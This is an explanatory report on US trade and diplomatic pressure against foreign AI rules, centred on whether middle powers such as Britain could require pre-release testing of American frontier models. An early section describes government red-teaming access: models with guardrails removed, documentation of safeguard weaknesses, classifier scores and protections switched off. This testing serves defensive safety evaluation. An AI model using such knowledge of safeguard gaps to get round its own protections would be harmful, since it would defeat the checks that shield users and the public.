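# US government opposition to foreign regulation of American AI companies since 2025

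## Voluntary testing, mandatory access and the tools of US trade retaliation

Since early 2025, the administration of President Donald Trump has opposed foreign laws that regulate American technology companies, including developers of artificial intelligence (AI). It has threatened tariffs, opened trade investigations and suspended a technology agreement. Many of the disputes concern taxes on online companies, content rules or competition law. They matter for AI because some governments also want to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, before companies release them, and American companies build many of those models.

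The problem is sharpest for middle powers such as Britain, Canada, South Korea, Japan and Australia, which have economic and diplomatic weight, but less than the United States or China. The European Union, a much larger market, is a useful comparison. In Britain, government scientists already test frontier models, but only when the developer agrees. Requiring developers to allow testing would impose a new obligation on American companies, and Washington treats such obligations as grounds for a trade dispute. Whether the threat of retaliation is enough to stop a government from requiring tests depends partly on what a legal duty would add to voluntary testing, and partly on how the United States can lawfully respond.

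### How voluntary testing works

In voluntary testing, a government body evaluates a model with the developer's consent and on agreed terms. The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) for this work in November 2023. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The American arrangement began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set a framework for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude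 3.5 Sonnet during a "limited period of pre-deployment access", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

Early access alone does not get a tester very far. A commercial model reaches the public behind several layers of protection: training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, separate programs called classifiers that screen questions and answers, and a system that bans suspicious accounts. A tester who meets all of these at once learns something about the finished product and rather little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. So the developers have handed over a good deal more. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what AISI received from May 2025 onward, as the company prepared ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5:

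- prototypes of safeguards that the public never saw
- "helpful-only" versions of models, with certain guardrails removed
- internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse
- the option of having particular protections switched off during a test

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar package: models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and live access to classifier scores.

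To support this work, OpenAI built custom configurations for AISI and met with its team roughly every week, while Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. The companies say they benefited. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Government testers also found a weakness that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix a single flaw. These are the companies' own accounts, published on the same day, and neither company had much reason to discuss what it withheld. However, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both firms gave it the in-depth access the work required. The practice continued into 2026. According to OpenAI, AISI ran one of the company's models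 with its cyber classifiers disabled in a cyber evaluation that began that July.

Developers provide everything on that list voluntarily and can withhold any of it. They can supply a model late, with every safeguard running, or not at all. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and that only legislation could give it one. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator. According to the committee, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose incidents, or that it will act when public testers and its own staff disagree about how safe the model is.

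Developers have refused to give AISI models before release. In 2024 a parliamentary committee was already worried, Computer Weekly reported, by accounts that AISI could not get some models for pre-release testing, although companies had agreed to this at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. A clearer case came on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without submitting it to AISI, while giving access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic broke no law and faced no penalty. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that a later review can still find problems, but that AISI missed the period in which a developer can change the safeguards before launch.

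### What a legal duty would change

Mandatory access is a legal duty on a developer to let a public authority examine a model, with penalties for refusal. A law of this kind has to settle four substantive questions: which models it covers, when the duty begins, how deep the examination may go, and what the penalty for refusal is.

A law requiring access to models for testing has to specify when developers must provide it. The obvious deadline, some period before a model goes on sale in the country concerned, can come after the model is already in use. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, and the Commons committee lists weak controls on such use as a separate gap. A developer may also release a model to a few domestic customers and none abroad. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first, so a British duty triggered by release on the British market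 would not have applied to it then.

The depth of access matters just as much. A company might satisfy a statute that required only "access" by providing an ordinary account with all the safeguards running, which is less than OpenAI and Anthropic have given voluntarily. To match existing practice, the law would have to name helpful-only versions, safeguard documents and the switching-off of protections, and legislators would have to update it as the technology changed. It could not easily compel the weekly meetings or the bespoke engineering. Defenders of the voluntary model have a fair point that a company under legal compulsion may supply only what the statute lists. Still, companies could cooperate beyond the legal minimum, and their own accounts suggest that they gain enough from the testing to want it to continue.

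A right to examine a model also differs from a right to stop its release. The Commons committee treats the lack of statutory access powers and of a power to halt deployment as separate gaps. A research group wants to combine such powers in a dedicated British regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*. A government could adopt the power to compel access without the others, and American companies would then have less to object to.

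Geography is another obstacle, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, which the Commons committee describes as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". If the model, the computers that run it and the engineers who understand it are all in California, a British inspector has no site in the UK to visit. A British court can issue an order, but American courts do not ordinarily collect other countries' regulatory fines.

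A government controls its own market. It can fine a local subsidiary, seize assets and revenue inside the country, bar public bodies from buying a product or, as a last resort, ban its sale. The force of these measures depends on the size of the market. A company with billions in European revenue has a strong reason to comply with a European order, but it might do without a smaller country's market for a few months. A sales ban also hurts the country that imposes it, because its businesses and public services lose the model while their competitors elsewhere keep it. The most effective measures are also the ones that provoke Washington. In July 2026, Trump responded to European Union fines on American technology companies by threatening a trade investigation, as CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported.

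### Section 301, step by step

Trump had in mind an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US law for responding to foreign practices that the government finds unfair to American commerce. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which also negotiates trade deals, runs these investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, notes that the statute defines commerce to include services and investment. The law therefore covers a foreign rule that hampers the sale of an AI service, just as it covers a barrier to steel.

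USTR can start a Section 301 case itself or in response to a petition. Any interested person may file a petition, including an American AI company or a trade association acting for several, and USTR then has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. USTR's list of cases, *Section 301 Investigations*, includes a petition over South Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang.

Once it opens a case, USTR must ask the foreign government for consultations. If the complaint rests on a trade agreement and the talks fail, USTR must also use that agreement's dispute procedure where one applies. Meanwhile it publishes a notice, invites written comments and holds a hearing before the Section 301 Committee, an interagency group that recommends what to do. For example, according to EY's *US Trade Representative initiates Section 301 investigations into structural excess capacity* (2026), USTR opened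 an investigation into excess industrial capacity on 11 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April. Hearings were to begin on 5 May, with five minutes for each witness's remarks and a week afterwards for rebuttals.

USTR then decides whether the practice meets the legal test. It must act if the foreign government has violated a trade agreement or if the government's conduct is "unjustifiable" and burdens or restricts American commerce, and it may act if the conduct is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens or restricts that commerce.

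A dispute over AI testing would more likely fall under the second branch, which is broad. The Trade Act's definition of "unreasonable" covers conduct that is unfair and inequitable even if it violates no international legal right of the United States. The conduct can be unreasonable or discriminatory and need not be both. A testing law that treated American, Chinese and domestic developers exactly alike would have a good defense against a charge of discrimination, but USTR could still call it unreasonable. USTR would have to show a burden on commerce, and it could point to the cost of preparing a model for testing, a delayed launch or the risk of leaked secrets. The first branch could also apply if a country had promised in a trade agreement not to demand source code and its testing law broke that promise.

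For cases outside trade agreements, the statute allows at most 12 months from the opening of the investigation to the determination and sets no comparable minimum. According to an older edition of the same guide (Congressional Research Service, 2020), USTR must carry out any retaliation within 30 days of deciding on it, though it may be able to delay. The investigation of Brazil took about eleven months, while one covering 60 economies took about three.

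The remedies are tariffs and other import restrictions, the withdrawal of trade concessions, or a binding agreement in which the foreign government ends the practice or compensates the United States. *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Into Excess Supply, Forced Labor Prohibitions* (Semmel, Braverman and Sprenkel, 2026) also mentions fees and restrictions on services. When action is mandatory, its value must match the burden on American commerce. The guide gives no such limit for discretionary action, which the statute requires only to be "appropriate".

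The Trade Act allows the US to act against any goods or economic sector, including those not involved in the offending practice. Brazil is the clearest recent example. USTR's complaints included digital trade and electronic payments, and the US responded with a 25% tariff on goods, with exemptions. If a government passed an AI testing law, US tariffs could fall on its carmakers or farmers, who have no stake in AI testing but are politically influential at home.

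Section 301 tariffs lapse after four years unless someone asks for them to continue and USTR reviews the case. They can last much longer in practice: those on Chinese goods date from 2018, and USTR opened their second four-year review in May 2026. Settlements can also have lasting effects, because the law treats a breach of one as a violation of a trade agreement. If a country settled a dispute by promising never to compel access to AI models and later broke that promise, its case would move from the discretionary branch of Section 301 to the mandatory one.

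By November 2026 the second Trump administration had opened six investigations. The table combines the list in the guide with a finding that USTR (2026) announced later.

| Target and subject | Opened | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil: digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol and other matters | July 2025 | 25% tariff since July 2026, with exemptions |
| China: commitments under the 2020 "Phase One" trade deal | October 2025 | Ongoing |
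| 16 economies: excess industrial capacity | March 2026 | Findings against 14 of them; action proposed |
| 60 economies: bans on imports made with forced labour | March 2026 | Tariffs of 10% to 12.5% since July 2026, with exemptions |
| Vietnam: intellectual property | May 2026 | Ongoing |
| Germany: payment for pharmaceuticals | June 2026 | Ongoing |

None of the six is about AI testing. The German case is still a warning, because it concerns how an ally pays for medicines, which most governments would regard as their own business.

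A finding against a country does not always lead to a tariff. The first Trump administration investigated digital services taxes, which apply to the revenue of large online companies, in 11 jurisdictions. It found that some of the taxes discriminated against American firms, but immediately suspended its tariffs to allow time for negotiation. A suspended tariff may be more useful in negotiations than one in force, because the other side can still avoid it.

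### Why Section 301 became the main instrument

For most of 2025 the administration relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. This was faster than using Section 301, which requires an investigation and a hearing. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc., et al. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court reasoned that the act lets a president "regulate" imports, but a tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The ruling removed the legal basis for the "reciprocal" tariffs that Trump had first announced in April 2025.

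Trump replaced them almost at once with a 10% tariff on nearly all imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act, in force from 24 February. Section 122 tariffs end after 150 days unless Congress extends them, so this one was due to expire on 24 July. *Opportunity to Comment on Foreign Trade Practices with New Tariffs Looming* (Townsend, Lo and colleagues, 2026) described it as apparently a placeholder for tariffs under other laws. USTR opened its two largest Section 301 investigations in the second week of March, and the forced-labour tariffs were ready when the Section 122 tariff expired.

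Section 301 suited the purpose because it sets no fixed cap on the rate or scope of a tariff, and its tariffs can last years beyond a 150-day deadline. Semmel and colleagues expected more lawsuits but noted that courts have tended to defer to its use. Officials were open about the aim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected tariff rates to return to their old level. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer named practices that might be targeted next, including digital services taxes and discrimination against American technology companies and digital services. The second category is broad enough to cover an AI law.

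The ruling slowed the tariff threat to governments considering mandatory access but did not remove it. Before February 2026, a president could announce a new tariff on a country during a dispute and rely on IEEPA to impose it. Now USTR must open a case, hear objections and publish a finding that the practice burdens American commerce, which gives the target months to negotiate or find allies. The forced-labour case suggests that this delay can offer little protection. It covered 60 economies, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, and went from opening to tariffs in about four months.

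### How pressure reaches a government

Tariffs are the most visible form of retaliation and the easiest to document, because an official notice records the date and rate of each one. They are also blunt, and several middle powers already face American tariffs for reasons unrelated to technology, so a new threat has to be judged by how much it would add to them.

Washington can also suspend cooperation, as it has done with a technology agreement with Britain. A suspension requires no investigation or finding, and the administration can reverse it as quickly as it imposed it. The damage is harder to estimate than a tariff's, since much of it is the loss of joint research and investment that might not have happened anyway.

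Loss of access to the models is the newest channel, and probably the most serious for AI policy. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of US government action. In September, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews; AISI regained access after 17 days. Neither episode was a punishment for foreign regulation. The first affected users everywhere, and the stated reason for the second was the order in which governments should see new models. But together they showed that Washington can interrupt access at short notice, and that a testing body with no legal powers has little recourse.

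The last channel, regulatory chill, requires no American action. A government weakens, delays or drops a rule because it expects retaliation. This may be the most effective form of pressure, but it is the hardest to prove, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves few traces and ministers usually have several reasons for not introducing it. A possible example came in December 2026, when British business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent testing and warned that unilateral British regulation could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds also pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China. That argument concerns whether a British law could work, and it would hold without any American threat. The warning about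 access is closer to chill, though Britain could lose access either because an American official retaliated or because a company decided that a modest market did not justify the work of complying.

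## What the Trump administration has said about foreign AI rules

A government considering an AI testing law has to guess how Washington would respond, mainly from American officials' public statements. Since February 2025, those officials have commented often on foreign rules, mostly on taxes, online speech and competition law. They have said much less about AI and very little about testing models, but several of their statements are worded broadly enough to cover a testing law without mentioning one.

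### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025, three weeks into the second Trump administration, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France hosted with India. The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about AI safety. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

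Vance made four main points: American AI would remain the world's standard and other countries' preferred choice, excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and the technology should create jobs for American workers. He wanted international rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and he invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". He said the administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

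Vance then criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content, for policing "so-called misinformation". He also complained that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, imposed such high compliance costs on small firms that some had blocked European users. He did not name the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, whose first prohibitions had taken effect nine days earlier, or mention any foreign rule on testing models. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, praised the speech more broadly as a rejection of European-style precaution and counted the AI Act among the policies holding Europe back.

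Vance said little about safety itself. His best-known line, which The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* put at the top of its transcript, was that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), a lightly edited version of the whole speech, includes his more substantial argument that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This argument has some force against a testing law, because a start-up would find compliance harder than Google would, but less against a law that covers only frontier models, which few small companies can afford to build. Toward the end, Vance said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", a remark that Hodges (2025) quoted approvingly in *Vance Outlines an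 Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

European leaders responded to Vance at the summit. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that AI "has to be safe" and needs people's confidence, but promised to cut red tape. Macron called for global AI rules and offered Europe as a "third way" between the United States and China (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*). European businesses had been asking for simpler rules well before Vance arrived, so von der Leyen's promise may not have been a concession to him.

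### The declaration that America and Britain did not sign

More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The signatories pledged to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", to reduce digital divides and to protect human rights, linguistic diversity and intellectual property, as De Ruiter (2025) reported in *US Vice President JD Vance challenges Europe's 'excessive regulation' of AI*. The declaration was not binding and did not require anyone to test a model.

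Britain gave its own reasons for not signing. Tom Wells, a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer, said the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with national security. "This is not about the U.S.," he said. Vance thought governments were worrying too much about risk, whereas Britain wanted the declaration to cover one kind of risk more fully. That was consistent with British policy, since three days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Because of the timing, many observers suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington. That may have played some part, but the refusal is weak evidence of regulatory chill because Britain gave up no rule by not signing.

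Other middle powers, including Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, signed the Paris statement. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents it as a continuation of the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Britain's refusal to sign did not win it favourable treatment. Ten days later, Trump ordered officials to consider reopening a trade case against its digital services tax.

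### The memorandum of 21 February 2025

Trump's presidential memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties* is the closest thing the administration has to a written doctrine on foreign technology rules. Trump opened it with a list of grievances: digital services taxes, rules that burden American companies more than local ones, limits on moving data across borders, requirements that streaming services pay for local productions, and network usage fees. He said these measures violate American sovereignty and expose sensitive information to "potentially hostile foreign regulators".

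Under the central policy statement, the administration "will act", with tariffs and whatever other responses it considers necessary, when a foreign government uses its tax or regulatory system to impose a "fine, penalty, tax, or other burden" that meets a further condition. The burden must also be "discriminatory", "disproportionate", or "designed" to transfer large sums or intellectual property from American companies to that government or to domestic firms it favours.

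In deciding how to respond, officials must consider four kinds of foreign act:

- taxes on American companies, including those that may discriminate against them
- regulations that could inhibit the companies' "growth or intended operation"
- any act, policy or practice that could require a company to jeopardize its intellectual property
- anything else that undermines the companies' global competitiveness

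Trump divided the work among the Treasury, the Commerce Department and USTR.

| Responsible | Task |
|---|---|
| USTR | Decide whether to renew first-term Section 301 investigations of digital services taxes in France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain |
| USTR | Decide whether to investigate other countries' digital services taxes, and whether to challenge Canada's under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement |
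| Treasury, Commerce and USTR jointly | Identify foreign practices that harm American companies' competitiveness or intended operation, and recommend responses |
| Treasury, Commerce and USTR jointly | Investigate whether Britain or any EU country pushes American companies to undermine free speech or moderate content |
| Treasury, consulting Commerce and USTR | Determine which foreign taxes are discriminatory, extraterritorial or contrary to tax treaties |
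| USTR | Find ways to secure a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions |
| USTR, consulting Commerce and the president's trade counselor | Set up a process for American businesses to report foreign taxes and rules that harm them |

The fact sheet that the White House issued with the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation of American Innovation*, goes further in places. It describes an instruction to renew the tax investigations, whereas the memorandum only tells USTR to decide whether to renew them. It also promises scrutiny of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, neither of which the memorandum names. The memorandum is the better guide for a foreign ministry trying to work out what the United States has committed to.

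### Would the memorandum cover a compulsory model test?

Trump mentioned neither AI nor testing in the memorandum, so how it applies to AI testing rules depends on its general terms. Suppose Britain required every developer of a frontier model, British or foreign, to give AISI access for 30 days before release. The developer would have to supply documents describing the model's safeguards and a version without the usual guardrails, and would face a large fine if it refused.

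The law would easily meet the first condition, because a duty to prepare and hand over a special version of a product is a regulatory burden and the fine is a penalty. The second is harder to meet, because the burden must also be discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer funds or intellectual property.

As in a Section 301 case, Britain could defend itself against a charge of discrimination by treating all developers alike. American officials could reply that nearly all the companies the law affects in practice are American. They make that argument about digital services taxes, because few companies from other countries meet the revenue thresholds. The regulator's case is a little stronger for AI, since Chinese developers also build very capable models and would face the same duty.

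The memorandum does not define "disproportionate". A short test with a fixed deadline, for models that could help someone build a biological weapon, would be easy to defend as proportionate. The administration would have a much better case against a test that the testers could extend indefinitely while competitors released their own models.

Much of the intellectual property question depends on the word "designed". Safety tests are meant to find dangerous capabilities, not to acquire a company's technology. But testers would see valuable secrets, including how the safeguards work and where they fail, and the developer would have to trust a foreign government to protect those secrets. The risk would be greatest if the law required the developer to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copied them could run the model. The risk would be far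 smaller if testers accessed the model remotely on the developer's own computers.

A carefully drafted law might therefore fall outside the central policy statement, but it would be less likely to avoid the rest of the memorandum. Officials must consider any practice that *could* require a company to jeopardize its intellectual property, whatever the foreign government's purpose. A rule that delayed a launch could count as inhibiting a company's "intended operation". The three agencies must also identify harmful practices, including any that "disproportionately affect" American companies, even if the law is neutral and serves a good purpose. Almost any testing law for frontier models would currently affect American companies disproportionately.

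A government could apply the same thresholds to domestic and foreign developers, limit the length of a test, leave the weights with the company and punish testers who leak secrets. These choices would not prevent an American complaint, but they would make it harder to justify to a court, to Congress or to other allies. The memorandum directs officials on what to look for but gives them no new power to impose tariffs, so a response would still need a basis in a statute such as Section 301.

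### The AI Action Plan

In Paris, Vance had promised a plan that would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The White House published it on 23 July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. One of its three parts deals with international diplomacy and security.

In America's AI Action Plan, the White House criticised the AI governance work of international bodies including the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It argued that too many of their efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in these bodies to argue for approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

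The export policy gives allies a reason to cooperate. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would gather proposals from groups of companies for complete packages of chips, models, software and applications, and the government would help sell them to friendly countries. Otherwise, the White House reasoned, those countries would turn to America's rivals. Vance had made the same case in Paris, telling allies that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off", according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. A country that builds its public services on an American package gains a good product but also becomes more vulnerable if Washington later restricts the supply.

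The plan supports testing more than its reputation suggests. It assigns CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also calls for evaluations of Chinese models, partly to see whether their answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The administration therefore accepted that governments should examine frontier models before it had said anything specific about foreign governments doing so. CAISI's planned role closely resembles AISI's, and both relied on cooperation. A British minister could cite the plan to support testing, but not to support fining a company that refuses.

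### Tariffs, chips and "global governance"

On 25 August 2025, Trump wrote on Truth Social that digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations were all designed to harm American technology while sparing China's largest companies. He threatened every country that kept such measures with substantial additional tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips.

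The February memorandum had mentioned tariffs and unspecified "other responsive actions". The August post also threatened to restrict access to chips, which countries need to run AI. In a country with a government testing institute, this would harm both companies and the institute's testers, since both depend on advanced American processors. Trump's phrases correspond to familiar targets, namely digital services taxes, the Digital Services Act and the DMA, and he did not refer to AI regulation. But elsewhere in the post he wrote of digital "rules" and "regulations" in general, which he could interpret to include an AI law.

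A European Commission spokesperson responded the next day that the EU and its member states had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory. The Commission also denied that its digital laws targeted American companies, since they apply to firms wherever they are based. European officials have repeated this answer in most later disputes. It addresses the complaint about discrimination, but not the broader American objection that foreign governments should not impose heavy obligations on American companies.

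In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Secretary-General António Guterres took the opposite view at the same meeting and warned against leaving humanity's fate to an algorithm. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and would pioneer an AI system to help do so.

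Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and promoted the export programme. Macron told the summit that Europe was not blindly focused on regulation and was a safe place for innovation. This time the United States signed the closing declaration, as did China and Britain. The declaration relied on voluntary cooperation, which suggests that Washington objected less to joint statements on AI than to obligations and the institutions that might enforce them.

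If Canada or Britain required access to models under its own statute, no international body would gain any authority, so Kratsios's objection to global governance would not strictly apply. In practice, the distinction could blur if several middle powers agreed on common tests and accepted one another's results, which would spare developers from repeating the same work in each country. American officials could see such an arrangement as a saving for American companies or as the beginning of an international regulator.

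In September 2026 the United States used its year as host of the G20 to urge economic ministers to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held a meeting in North Carolina that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia attended, according to Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders to Hop on Trump’s Anti-Regulation Train*. In video addresses, Elon Musk criticised EU technology rules and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed restrictions on open-weight models, whose core components are publicly available. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, however, asked the officials to set up safety tests for AI systems, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

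### Trump in Shenzhen

Trump made his most direct statement to foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, China, at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), whose members include Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. He said AI, which his administration prefers to call "super intelligence", was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

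News organisations disagree about what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on reports that White House pool journalists circulate to colleagues, also has "robust". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), based on reporting by the French agency AFP, has "any form of globalist regulation". CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) and the Associated Press's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) also use "globalist". The two words sound somewhat alike, and a pool reporter could have misheard. More of these outlets report "globalist", which also fits what Kratsios had been saying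 for over a year.

Which word Trump used matters for a government with a testing bill. If he opposed "globalist" regulation, he was rejecting international rules and might tolerate a national law. If he opposed "robust" regulation, his objection would cover any strong law, including one that a single country passed for its own market. The reports agree on the rest of the sentence, in which he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology and added that "we won't allow that to happen". Those words could cover a law that made release depend on a government test, whichever kind of regulation he named.

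Trump threatened no consequences in the speech. IANS noted that the excerpts identified no new executive action, legislative proposal or rule that he wanted withdrawn. The speech expressed opposition but was much vaguer than the August 2025 threat. President Xi Jinping of China, speaking at the same summit, called for AI to remain under human control, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The contrast is awkward for American allies who want stronger safety rules, because they risk appearing to side with Beijing.

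### How the American arguments apply to testing

American officials have given three main reasons for opposing foreign technology rules: discrimination against American companies, threats to free speech and competition with China. They developed these arguments largely in disputes over taxes, platforms and content, and some do not apply well to model testing.

Of the administration's objections, the one about free speech applies least to compulsory tests of AI models. Vance objected to governments deciding which opinions adults may read, and testing whether a model can find security flaws in a power grid's software doesn't restrict anyone's opinions. The objection would apply if a foreign regulator also tested models for misinformation or offensive content and required changes. The speech investigation in the February memorandum already covers rules that affect how American companies develop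 products, as well as how they run them. A government that wanted to avoid the free speech dispute could limit compulsory tests to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems.

The complaint about discrimination applies better, because a law for the most capable models will mostly affect American developers. But it affects them because they build those models, and a government cannot test the most capable models without testing theirs. A testing body also raises little or no money, whereas a digital services tax gives a government an obvious financial motive because it raises money from foreign companies. Testing may also give developers something useful, as AISI's vulnerability reports have done.

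Competition with China is the argument with the most weight in Washington. If a foreign government's test delays an American model, a Chinese rival may catch up in the meantime. The strength of this argument depends on how long the test takes and whether it delays release everywhere or only in one country. Competition with China is also a reason to support compulsory tests, since they would give allied governments a right to examine Chinese models, which the Action Plan called for American evaluators to study. Chinese developers release many of their best models openly, so testers can often examine those without any law, and compulsion would mainly help with models that companies keep closed.

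None of the administration's major statements from Paris to Shenzhen contains an explicit threat to punish a country for requiring safety tests, though American objections to the EU's code of practice for AI developers come closer to one. By 2026 the administration was seeking early access to new models for its own agencies, which makes it harder for American officials to argue that pre-release testing is useless or intolerably slow. They can still argue that only the American government should be able to require it of American companies, on the principle, stated in the White House fact sheet of February 2025, that the United States, "not foreign governments", should govern American products and services.

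## Digital services taxes in Canada and Britain

Canada and Britain adopted similar digital services taxes but responded in opposite ways to American opposition, which began before Trump's second term. Canada withdrew its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks. Britain introduced its tax in 2020 and was still collecting it in late October 2026.

Governments adopted digital services taxes because a large online company can earn a great deal from a country's users while reporting its profits elsewhere. In its first round of Section 301 cases, the US Trade Representative announced 25% duties and then suspended them. Allen, Leiter and colleagues report in *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* that the United States never collected the duties. In October 2021, after the suspension, France, Britain and other European governments promised to withdraw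 their taxes once Pillar One, a global agreement on taxing multinationals, took effect. Pillar One then stalled, so the taxes stayed in place.

### Canada, 27 to 30 June 2025

In 2023 Canada refused to join most other countries in extending a freeze on new digital taxes, and in June 2024 its parliament passed a digital services tax. The tax was 3% of revenue from online marketplaces, advertising, social media and user data. It applied to companies with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue and more than C$20 million in Canadian digital revenue. The Biden administration objected too, and requested formal consultations under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) that August.

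Parliament had backdated the tax to 2022, so the first payment, due on 30 June 2025, covered three years. American companies expected to owe about US$2 billion. Prime Minister Mark Carney was then negotiating with Trump over American tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars, and earlier in June his finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had said that the tax would go ahead. The government reversed itself over a single weekend:

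- **Friday 27 June:** Trump ended all trade talks with Canada in a social media post, with immediate effect. He called the tax a "direct and blatant attack" on the United States and said he would tell Canada within seven days what tariff it would pay.
- **Sunday 29 June:** Carney spoke to Trump. That night Champagne announced that Canada would cancel the tax, and that the two leaders would resume negotiations and aim for a deal by 21 July.
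- **Monday 30 June:** The payment date passed and Canada did not collect the money. The White House confirmed that talks were back on, and its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that Carney had "caved".

Ending the talks was retaliation that happened. The tariff was only a threat, and Trump had not named a rate.

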